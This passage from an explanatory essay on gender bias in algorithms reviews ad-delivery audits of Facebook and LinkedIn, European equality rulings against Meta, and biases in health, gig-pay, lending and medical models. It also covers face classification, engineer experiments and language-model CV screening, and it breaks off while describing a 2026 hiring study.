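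The forestry company could still reach the woman, but it would have to bid more than $12.50 per click. Facebook told advertisers that adverts with higher relevance scores cost less to deliver. The platform's predictions therefore help set the price of reaching women, and an algorithm that optimises for cheap views then responds to that price.

### Separating the platform's choices from the advertiser's

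When an advert reaches mostly men, the advertiser may have targeted men, more men may have been online, or rivals may have outbid the advertiser for women. Ali and colleagues ruled out these explanations by running adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changing only the content. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts.

The first pair of adverts was for bodybuilding and cosmetics. Neither was aimed at one gender, but over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding advert were men and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advert were women. When the adverts contained only a link to a website, the gap was much smaller, with men making up 48% of the audience for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture restored the large gap.

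The researchers doubted that Facebook started out neutral and learned the skew from who clicked, because the skew was there from the start. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although there was no significant change in how often women and men clicked.

The researchers then made pictures that were 98% transparent. These looked like blank white squares on a phone, but the file still contained the original image data. When the adverts were aimed at all US users, those with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with invisible pictures of stereotypically female subjects. Visible versions of the same pictures gave similar results. People couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images and predicted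 who would be interested.

The researchers next advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and asked for clicks. The jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% men, and the supermarket cashier jobs one that was 85% women. Janitor jobs went to over 65% women. All of these adverts faced the same competition, so higher prices for women can't account for the differences between jobs. (A similar set of housing adverts showed little skew by gender, though some differed greatly by race.)

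These experiments established that the platform was making its own choices. Facebook could still defend those choices, because more men than women may have the experience to work as lumberjacks, and US law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires.

### Two pizza vans and a test of qualifications

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed that defence by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of women. Domino's and Instacart, for example, both need delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, according to a company report, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If an algorithm selects audiences only by qualifications, adverts for the two jobs should reach audiences with about the same share of women.

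The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. Women held about 14% of technical jobs at Nvidia and 35% at Netflix. Nationally, women made up 17.9% of sales staff at car dealers and 62% at jewellers. The researchers wrote neutral adverts for real vacancies and ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three different audiences.

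LinkedIn tells advertisers the county of the people who see an advert, but not their gender. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to upload only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half. A view in the first group of counties then meant a man had seen the advert.

To compare two adverts, they calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are women's shares of the views of each advert, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views, and s is women's share of both combined. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance in about one test in twenty if the adverts really reached the same mix of people.

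On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gender difference in the same direction as in the existing workforce, with more women seeing the adverts for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweller. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth only just crossed the threshold. With nine tests, there is a 37% chance of at least one false positive even if no real difference exists.

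That doesn't prove that LinkedIn was free of bias. In one audience, 232 of the 426 people known to have seen Instacart's advert were women (54%), compared with 233 of 474 for Domino's (49%). The gap is in the expected direction, but Z is only about 1.6. LinkedIn also hid the location of 31% to 44% of the views in that audience. A gap of a few points could easily have gone undetected, though probably not one as large as Facebook's.

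The researchers had asked both platforms for "conversions", meaning people likely to act on the advert, because an employer who wants applicants would probably choose that. They then repeated the Facebook test with "reach", which asks the platform to show an advert to as many people as possible, without predicting who will apply. The gaps shrank for all three kinds of job, but for each kind they remained significant in at least two of the three audiences. The advertiser's objective therefore seems to explain some of the skew, and Facebook's own choices the rest.

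Imana and colleagues matched the jobs by qualifications, but women and men may not have been equally interested in them. If women are more likely to click on an Instacart advert than on one for Domino's, the skew would come from accurate predictions. Even so, predictions about women in general are a poor reason to withhold a job advert from an individual woman. A shoe shop loses little if it skips people who probably won't buy, but a woman who would have liked to drive for Domino's loses the chance to apply and has no way of finding out that the advert existed.

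### The Dutch and French findings

Equality bodies in two countries have since ruled against Facebook's handling of job adverts. The evidence came from Global Witness, a British campaign group. It paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook, with neutral pictures and wording, in the Netherlands, France, Britain, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

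The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, says the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and did not. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise any it finds.

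Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal here. The campaigners compared mechanics with preschool teachers, so their figures are open to the objection that differences in qualifications explain them. Imana and colleagues designed their pairs to address this objection. Outsiders can't settle it without knowing who was online, what the software predicted and why. Meta can settle it, and the Institute decided against the company because it failed to do so.

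Meta declined to comment on the decision, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In 2023, a spokesperson said that Meta doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That statement doesn't address the complaint, because the campaigners and academic researchers found the skew in adverts they hadn't targeted by gender. During the Dutch proceedings, Meta accepted that gender can be one of the data points in the algorithm.

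The ban on targeting by gender may make the problem harder to fix. The employer with $700 could get an even split by running two separate campaigns, buying 412 views from women in one and 412 from men in the other, but not on a platform that bans such targeting. There, only the platform can correct the imbalance. The ban does stop deliberate exclusion, which is a real risk. In an earlier British test, Facebook approved job adverts from Global Witness that excluded women, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them.

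France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Neither decision is binding, though a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case reached it. The French body gave Meta three months to correct the problem, a period that ended in early 2026. When a recommendation has no effect, the French body can order the organisation to act by a set date and then publish a report naming the organisation, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026).

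In October 2026 the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı published *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, which included an interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group behind the complaint. She called the Dutch ruling a precedent, the first time a European equality body had confirmed that a big technology company has such a duty of care, but reported no change to the algorithm. According to the article, Meta had disputed Dutch jurisdiction throughout. The campaigners had also reported differences by age, but the Institute found no age discrimination.

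After lawsuits in the United States, Meta changed how it delivers housing, employment and credit adverts there, as Dotto reports, and Global Witness has criticised the company for not doing the same elsewhere. Complaints about job adverts continued after the lawsuits over targeting. In December 2022 an association of women truck drivers accused Meta of withholding job adverts from women and older people, according to a statement by its lawyers, Gupta Wessler, *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022).

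### When spending stands in for illness

In advertising, the objective at least measures what the advertiser is paying for. In other systems, the measure being optimised is a poor substitute for the goal, and it can be worse for one group than another. The best-documented case concerns race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software was meant to find the sickest people, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

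Cost understated how sick Black patients were, although it seems a sensible measure because sick people need more treatment and insurers record every payment. American health care spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. At the score that led to automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which means they had to be sicker to get the same help.

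The researchers then trained models on the same patients and the same input data, changing only the number each model had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The same result may not hold for women. Women generally see doctors more often than men, so spending might overstate their illness compared with men's, at least for some diseases. For others, late diagnosis could keep spending on women low. To find out, developers would have to compare women's and men's health at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for Black and white patients.

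Evidence this strong is hard to find for gender. One candidate is a lawsuit that closely resembles the example of days worked. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that 26 employees alleged in July 2026 that Meta had used AI and keystroke monitoring to choose people for layoffs, and that this disproportionately affected workers who had taken medical or parental leave or had disabilities. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta sued* reports their claim that the ranking failed to distinguish low productivity from approved absence. Someone on leave types nothing, so a count of keystrokes would make her look idle. Even if the employees prove these allegations, someone would still have to show that women fared worse, because men take parental leave too.

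### A bonus for uncertainty

The hiring study by Li, Raymond and Bergman tried a different kind of change. It kept the prediction and added a second term to the objective:

score = p + α × b

Here *p* is the predicted chance that an applicant would get the job if interviewed, *b* is a bonus that grows with the model's uncertainty about that prediction, and α sets how much weight the company gives to learning.

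For example, suppose the bonus equals 1/√n, where *n* is the number of similar people the company has already interviewed, and α is 0.5. A man with a common background has a predicted chance of 30%, based on 400 similar people. A woman with an unusual background has a predicted chance of 27%, based on 25. His bonus is 0.05 and hers is 0.20, so he scores 0.325 and she gets the interview with 0.37. If the company later interviews hundreds of people like her, their bonus shrinks to about the size of his, and the ranking then depends on the predicted chances.

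In the study, women's share of the model's picks was slightly lower with the uncertainty bonus than without it. Their gain over the recruiters' choices therefore came from optimising for success in interviews. The bonus mainly raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. Such a bonus favours groups that are rare in the data, which women often are not. Here, the company had already interviewed many women, which probably explains why the bonus didn't help them, as the model's predictions about them were less uncertain.

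### Equal rates and unequal earnings at Uber

A formula can also produce a gender gap without any auction, prediction or proxy for gender. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million American Uber drivers between 2015 and 2017. Uber's formula paid drivers for the distance and duration of each trip, with a multiplier when demand was strong. It didn't take gender into account, and drivers didn't negotiate their pay. Men still earned about 7% more per hour than women.

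The researchers traced the whole gap to three causes. Men drove somewhat faster, which accounted for roughly half of it. They also had more experience, because they worked more hours a week and were less likely to quit. Drivers earned more with experience as they learned which trips to take and where to wait. Men and women also drove in different places, largely because of where they lived and to a lesser extent because of safety. The researchers found no sign that passengers discriminated against women. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, which is a reason to treat the findings with caution, but it also gave them data that outsiders would not have had.

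This gap may not be bias, if bias means a difference that relevant circumstances don't justify. Differences in experience and speed seem to justify it. Two drivers who make the same trip at the same speed earn the same money, and passengers generally want to arrive sooner.

Uber decided which circumstances were relevant when it wrote its pay formula. At hypothetical rates of $1.00 a mile and $0.20 a minute, a driver who always has a passenger and averages 20 miles an hour earns $32 an hour, while one who averages 21 earns $33, or 3% more. Paying only by the minute would remove this gap but would also reward slow driving, so there are sound business reasons for rewarding distance. But those reasons still have to be given and weighed, because leaving gender out of the formula does not justify rewarding distance.

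The three causes also differ in how well they justify lower pay. Lower pay is easier to justify when a driver chooses to drive slowly than when a woman avoids a profitable district because it's dangerous for her at night. Experience falls in between, since women who look after children may have fewer hours in which to gain it. In each case the inequality begins outside the formula, as it does with historical bias, and the formula turns it into a difference in pay. Uber could reasonably answer that it can't be expected to offset every inequality in society, but it has some power to make night work safer.

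The result may not apply to drivers' pay today. The older formula was simple enough for researchers to analyse, but Uber has since moved many American drivers to fares that it quotes before each trip, using a calculation they can't check.

### When fairness costs profit

A rule that limits what a system may choose cannot raise its score on its own objective. If an even split had produced more views, the software would have chosen it already. The 176 lost views are therefore a real loss to an employer who wants views.

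Employers want good applicants, though, and views are only a means of getting them. The first few hundred men to see an advert will probably include many of the keenest, and the next few hundred will add less. Suppose, as a rough model, that the number of good applicants from each gender equals the square root of the number of people of that gender who see the advert. The $700 then gives these results:

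| How the employer spends $700 | Views by men | Views by women | Total views | Good applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest views | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| Even split | 412 | 412 | 824 | 40.6 |
| Most good applicants | 588 | 288 | 876 | 41.2 |

The plan that looked most efficient is the worst of the three. The plan that maximises applicants still reaches twice as many men as women, because views by men cost less, but switching to an even split loses less than 2% of the applicants. The size of this loss depends heavily on the assumption of diminishing returns. If the thousandth man were as likely to be a good applicant as the first, and women were no likelier than men, the employer would lose about 18% with an even split.

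Fairness therefore tends to cost a company little or nothing when the objective it measures is a poor substitute for the real one. The hiring model that raised women's share of interviews also picked people who were more likely to get the job. In lending, leaving gender out of a model can reduce both the lender's profit and women's access to credit. Companies have a good financial reason to find and correct such errors.

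Companies have much less reason to correct bias when the objective measures profit accurately and unequal treatment raises it. A lender that earns most from late fees, or a platform that sells ad space shown to women to the highest bidder, is meeting its own objective. Women who never see a job advert lose the chance to apply, but that loss appears in neither the employer's figures nor the platform's. Measuring the company's objective more accurately won't remove that kind of bias, so the company has to accept a lower profit or a regulator has to require it to.

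## Assumptions that designers leave untested

Someone has to write down an objective before a computer can optimise it, so other people can at least question it. Developers rarely write down their assumptions, such as that women and men need the same cut-off or that a model without gender data must be fair, so people seldom test them.

### One model suits everybody

Suppose a blood marker averages 60 in men with a disease and 30 in healthy men, and levels in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Developers whose records come almost entirely from men will set the cut-off halfway between the averages, at 45, and treat anyone above it as ill. The test then misses about 7% of ill men and flags about 7% of healthy men.

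Women's levels are 15 points lower than men's among both the ill and the healthy, so ill women average 45 and healthy women 15. The marker separates ill women from healthy women as well as it separates ill men from healthy men, but half of the ill women have levels below the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Ill men missed | Ill women missed | Healthy men flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
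| 45 for everybody | 7% | 50% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 37.5 for everybody | 1% | 23% | 23% | 1% |
| 45 for men, 30 for women | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If the developers collect data from equal numbers of women and men and choose the single cut-off that makes the fewest errors, it will be 37.5. That cut-off still misses 23% of ill women, and it now flags 23% of healthy men as ill. This is called aggregation bias, and more data can't fix it while the model has to apply one rule to everybody.

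Telling a medical model each patient's sex is enough if the model only has to lower a marker's cut-off by 15 for women. That wouldn't work if the marker rose steeply with illness in men and only slightly in women. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) compares three ways of using characteristics such as sex in medical models. Developers can add each characteristic as a feature, add a feature for each combination of characteristics (such as older women), or train a separate model for each group.

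Hospitals have tried separate cut-offs for women and men for troponin, the standard blood marker of a heart attack. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2019) reports a trial with 48,282 patients at ten hospitals, which introduced a more sensitive test with a cut-off of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. Together, the new test and cut-offs identified 42% more women and 6% more men with heart damage.

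The women's health didn't measurably improve. Before the cut-off changed, 18% of women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, and afterwards 17% did. Doctors treated these women about half as often as the men. For example, 15% of the women and 34% of the men had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Some of the women may not have needed one, but a better cut-off can't help patients if doctors don't act on the result.

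A model can also replace the fixed cut-off with a probability for each patient. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* describes one that combines troponin with sex, age, other illnesses and the time since symptoms began. On arrival, it classed 61% of patients as unlikely to be having a heart attack, compared with 27% for fixed cut-offs, with about the same reliability. But the review *Acute coronary syndromes* notes that in a later test, a standard hospital procedure was slightly more reliable than the model at ruling out heart attacks.

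### Separate models for women and men

The case for fully separate models for women and men looks strong in abdominal aortic aneurysm. Men develop this swelling of the body's main artery more often, but women's aneurysms burst three to four times as often, and at smaller diameters. US guidelines already recommend surgery at 5.0 centimetres for women and 5.5 for men.

In *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2025), Kerr, Sen and colleagues used scans and records from 159 women and 378 men to build models that predicted whether an aneurysm would stay stable or become "unstable", meaning that it burst or surgeons repaired it. They trained one model on everyone and a separate model on each sex, and repeated this with five random divisions of the data.

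The paper emphasises the best of the five results, an AUC of 0.946 for the women's model and 0.838 for women in the general model. The averages across all five are 0.87 and 0.80, which is still an improvement. Accuracy, however, fell from 86% in the general model to 82% in the women's model. Classifying every woman as stable would have been 77% accurate.

Only 36 of the women had unstable aneurysms. Each test of the women's model covered about 31 women, around seven of whom had unstable aneurysms, so a difference of four percentage points in accuracy means that roughly one more woman was classified correctly. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The general model's AUC averages 0.86 for all patients, but only 0.80 for women and 0.72 for men. A second comparison in the same paper gives 0.67 for women in what appears to be the same model.

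Also, of the 36 aneurysms in women that were labelled unstable, 31 got that label because surgeons repaired them, and only five burst. Because guidelines tell surgeons to operate on women at a smaller diameter, a model trained only on women may predict surgeons' decisions better without predicting ruptures any better. Kerr and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and it doesn't yet justify separate models in hospitals.

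Splitting the data by sex also leaves each model with fewer patients to learn from. Straw and colleagues trained sex-specific models on two sets of heart patients' records. In the smaller set, these models did no better for the sex they were trained on than models trained on both, but in the larger set, training only on women raised accuracy for women from 85.5% to 90.7%. The loss of data matters less when developers start with far more of it. Researchers built GRACE 3.0, a sex-specific score for heart patients' risk of dying, from the records of 386,591 people. *The role of artificial intelligence in cardiovascular research* reports that the score moved a significant number of women into the high-risk group.

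A compromise is to share most of the model and separate only its last step. Prity, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, did this to diagnose autism from brain scans and behavioural scores. Doctors diagnose autism about four times as often in males as in females. One network, trained on both sexes, summarised each patient's data, and two small final layers, one for each sex, turned the summary into a diagnosis. The AUC was 0.89 for males and 0.86 for females.

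### Ignoring gender is neutral

In 2019 Apple Card, a credit card run with the bank Goldman Sachs, faced accusations of discriminating against women. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, one woman was refused a higher credit limit, although her husband's limit was 20 times as high and his credit record was worse. Goldman Sachs answered that "we do not know your gender or marital status", and New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair-lending law.

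The bank's answer would settle the matter only if models without gender data were always neutral. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested this in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. They trained models on a public dataset of more than 300,000 borrowers from the lender Home Credit and simulated three kinds of law. Singapore's law lets lenders collect and use gender data. European Union law lets lenders collect the data but not use it in decisions about individuals, and United States law prohibits both for this type of loan.

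In lending, excluding gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%. The discrimination measure compares the repayment rates of approved women and approved men. If the women repay more often, the lender has probably held women to a higher standard. In one simulation, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting lenders use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% without changing men's.

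Leaving gender out of a lending model can disadvantage women, because they repay more reliably than men with the same record. Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of women and 14% of men with three years of work experience would default, and the lender accepts a risk of up to 12%. About 80% of past borrowers are men, so a model without gender estimates a default rate of 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.8% and rejects everybody with three years' experience. A model that uses gender accepts the women. If the records contained equal numbers of men and women but the model still ignored gender, the estimate would fall to 11% and the lender would accept everybody, including men whose risk is too high.

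That explanation fits simple statistical models best. In the machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced the discrimination to changes in the rest of the training process. Some features help a model only in combination with gender. For instance, if having children predicted better repayment by women and worse repayment by men, it might look useless in data that pooled women and men, and developers or their software would drop it, so the model would lose that information as well.

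*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 on a large US platform that doesn't use gender. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates accordingly, loans to women and men should earn about the same. The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that it charged women too much relative to their risk.

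Coots and colleagues found that the platform's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans did not explain why women's loans were more profitable, because men were the riskier group. The gap also remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had taken the first offer, so women shopping around less for a better rate could not fully explain it. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a similar model from the same data. It predicted men's defaults correctly and slightly overestimated women's.

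*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) compares one pooled model with separate models for women and men, using data from a company that issues credit cards through a delivery app in Mexico, where lenders are allowed to use gender. The separate models approved 12.3% of the women whom the pooled model rejected, and rejected 4.0% of those it approved. Together with the paper's other figures, this implies that of every 1,000 women who applied, about 56 would gain a card and 22 would lose one. The default rate stayed at about 10%, and the number of men approved hardly changed.

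Developers could easily overlook all this if they check only overall accuracy, which barely depends on gender. The AUC was 0.752 for the Mexican pooled model and 0.750 for the separate ones. In the American audit it was 0.665 without gender and race and 0.667 with them. *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (Andreeva and Matuszyk, 2019) likewise found that removing gender from a European bank's model for car loans didn't change its accuracy, although the shares of women and men it accepted could still shift.

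Using gender also has drawbacks. A creditworthy man with three years' experience would be refused a loan because other men default, which is as hard to justify as penalising a woman for the average behaviour of women. The same reasoning can hurt other groups. In the American audit, a model that used race and gender would have approved 1.5 percentage points more women but 3 points fewer Black applicants, because the original model underestimated Black applicants' risk.

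Lending is a favourable case for letting a model use gender, because repayment is a fairly objective label and women repay more reliably. If the label is instead a biased manager's decision, a model that uses gender can copy the bias exactly, and removing gender is at least a first step. Developers therefore have to check what the label records before deciding whether to hide gender from the model.

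### The male body, voice or career is the standard case

In an example from INSEAD Knowledge, women have less experience than men on average, but a woman with three years' experience is as good a credit risk as a man with five. A lender that requires five years from everybody has therefore based its standard on men's careers. The rule looks neutral because it doesn't mention gender. An employer who treats uninterrupted employment as a sign of quality makes the same mistake if the people with gaps were caring for children and do the job just as well.

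Medical models can favour men even when women supply much of the data. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) varied the share of women in the training images and found that models trained on both sexes tended to work better for men, whatever that share was. This differs from the Argentine experiment with chest X-rays, in which models did worst on whichever sex was missing from the training data. A version of the skin model that also learned to predict the patient's sex removed the gap when the training data were balanced. The researchers suggest that this version needs enough images of women to learn from, but they haven't established why the other models favoured men.

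A model can also perform better for the underrepresented group. Men made up 70% of the patients in the aneurysm study, yet the general model's average AUC was higher for women (0.80) than for men (0.72). A mostly male dataset is a reason to test a model on women, but developers can't predict the result from the imbalance.

Speech recognition is often cited as a technology built around men's voices, but the evidence is mixed. The linguist Rachael Tatman reported in 2017 that YouTube's automatic captions made more mistakes with women's speech. Later that year, she and Conner Kasten tested YouTube and Microsoft's Bing on other recordings and found no reliable difference between women and men. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five companies' systems got about 41% of words wrong for Black men and 30% for Black women. Current systems make far fewer mistakes overall, so these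 gaps may not persist.

### Gender is binary and visible in a face or name

Software that guesses gender from a photograph usually has two possible answers, so it is wrong about every non-binary person, however good its training data. In 2019 Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested commercial face-analysis services, which correctly classified women who were not transgender about 98% of the time but labelled trans men as women up to 38% of the time. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender prediction from its face software.

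A form that offers only "male" or "female" also limits the remedies for aggregation bias. For the invented blood marker, a doctor has to choose between a cut-off of 45 and one of 30. If the marker depends on hormones, the right cut-off for a trans man who takes testosterone may be 45, even if his record says "female". If it depends on the size of an organ, the right cut-off may be 30. A single field for sex or gender can't record both his hormones and his organs, and a doctor who relies on it may miss his illness. Recording them separately would help him and give the model better information about everybody else.

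Researchers who audit a system often have to guess people's gender. American lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their gender, so Coots and colleagues used probabilities based on first names. Kelley and colleagues could infer borrowers' gender from other data with up to 91% accuracy. These guesses let researchers measure bias they otherwise couldn't, but wrong guesses usually make gender gaps look smaller than they are.

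Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the two groups are equally large, and an auditor assigns the wrong gender to 10% of each. The people labelled as women are then 90% women and 10% men, with an approval rate of 61%. The rate for those labelled as men is 69%. The true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 8. In general, with equal groups and an error rate of *e* in both,

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

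The effect is larger when women are a minority. If they are 20% of applicants, the same 10% error rate means that 8 of every 26 people labelled as women are men, and the measured gap falls to 6.7 points. This formula applies only if mistakes are random. Names used by both sexes, or unfamiliar to the software, may belong mostly to people from particular countries, in which case the audit is least reliable for those people.

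An audit that infers gender from names has no category for non-binary people. The auditor would count non-binary applicants as women or men, so the audit could show equal approval rates for those two groups even if the lender rejected every non-binary applicant.

### A more diverse team would have noticed

Women hold a minority of AI jobs, although estimates vary with how those jobs are defined. The World Economic Forum put their share at about 30% in 2023, using LinkedIn data, and the Berlin think tank Interface put it at 22% in 2024. Many people conclude that teams with more women would build less biased systems. This is a reasonable guess, since a woman who tries a product is more likely to notice if it fails women.

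Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested part of this idea on about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of personal details found on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers had everyone's real test score, so they didn't have to rely on a manager's opinion of who was good at mathematics.

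The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and another received data from a representative sample. The other two received the unrepresentative data with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased or that reminder plus a short, plain guide to correcting an unrepresentative sample. The researchers also ran a swap test on the finished programs.

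The training data mattered most. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those who received it worked longer and responded more to rewards for accuracy. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

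The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men, or that engineers who showed less bias on an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers wrote less biased programs than other engineers. This is useful evidence against expecting a woman's presence to make a model less biased, but the experiment included only about 115 women and could have missed a modest difference.

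Mixed teams had another advantage. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, while a man's and a woman's errors had less in common, so averaging their predictions cancelled more of the errors. If each program's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the average of the two has a variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Suppose the prediction errors of programs written by two men have a correlation of 0.8, and those of programs written by a man and a woman have a correlation of 0.6. If each program's errors have variance σ², averaging the two programs' predictions reduces the variance to 0.9σ² for the men and 0.8σ² for the mixed pair. However, if both programs underestimate women by five points, their average does too. Mixed teams can therefore make better predictions without making less biased ones.

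The experiment did not test the stage at which diversity may matter most, when a team decides what to predict, what data to collect and how to measure success. Cowgill and colleagues had already made those decisions, and the engineers worked alone, so nobody could object that the data were unrepresentative and ask for better ones, or propose predicting something else. A team member who knows that maternity leave reduces the number of days worked on an employee's record could prevent a fault that careful programming would not remove, provided that her colleagues listen to her.

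Choosing a voice assistant's default voice is one such early decision. In its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, criticised technology companies for giving assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa female voices by default. UNESCO argued that this presents women as obliging helpers, and linked the choice to the companies' mostly male engineering teams. It also objected to the assistants' meek or flirtatious replies to abuse, such as the Siri response to a sexist insult that gave the report its title.

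Companies defended giving assistants female voices by citing research on customer preferences. That research may be right, but people may prefer a woman's voice because they are used to women in that role, in which case a female default reinforces the habit. UNESCO's argument was also incomplete, because it didn't show that talking to Siri changes how people treat women.

Apple had changed Siri's reply to the insult before UNESCO's report came out. In 2021 Apple stopped giving new English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose a voice. Amazon added a masculine voice for Alexa the same year, but kept the feminine one as the default.

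## Language models in hiring: which way the bias now runs

Recruiters now use language models to sort CVs, and applicants use the same models to write them. Amazon's abandoned tool marked down the word "women's", but in most experiments newer models have slightly favoured women over men with identical CVs. However, they tend to suggest lower pay for women, and a large study from November 2026 found that they give women lower scores in occupations where few women work.

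### How a language model screens CVs

Amazon trained its models on CVs it had received, but employers who use a general-purpose language model usually don't train it themselves. They give the model a job description and one or more CVs, then instruct it to, for example, score a CV from 0 to 100, answer yes or no on whether to interview a candidate, or choose between two candidates. Whatever the model has learned about women and men comes from its pretraining and post-training, not from the employer's past decisions.

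Another method, which involves no instruction, turns the job description and each CV into vectors, much like word embeddings, and ranks the CVs by how close they are to the description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* summarises a study that tested open-source models this way. The study's results may not hold for chat models that answer a recruiter's question, which are the kind tested in all the experiments below.

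Post-training can change the job stereotypes that a model learned in pretraining. The stereotypes may weaken if raters mark down stereotyped judgements of candidates, but if raters mark down only openly sexist remarks, the stereotypes may just become harder to see, because someone who reads a woman's score of 78 can't tell that the same application from a man would have scored 80. Post-training can also overcorrect, so that the model favours women.

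Suppose that before post-training a model picks a woman over an equally good man 45% of the time for an engineering job and 55% of the time for a nursing job. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), these are about −0.2 and +0.2. If post-training adds 0.3 to both, the model picks the woman 52% of the time for engineering and 62% for nursing. It now favours women in both jobs, but the stereotype is as strong as before, since the two jobs are still 0.4 apart. An auditor could correctly report a bias against men by looking at the average, or a stereotype about women's work by comparing the two jobs.

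### Opposite gaps that cancel out

*Automating inequality?* tested both the writing and the screening of CVs. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The researchers had registered a plan in May 2024, which Elass et al. (2024) set out in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. They would describe the job seeker to a model as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

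*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes the results in detail. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 to write 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, with each model writing 60 per occupation. They then had models score the candidates and recommend salaries.

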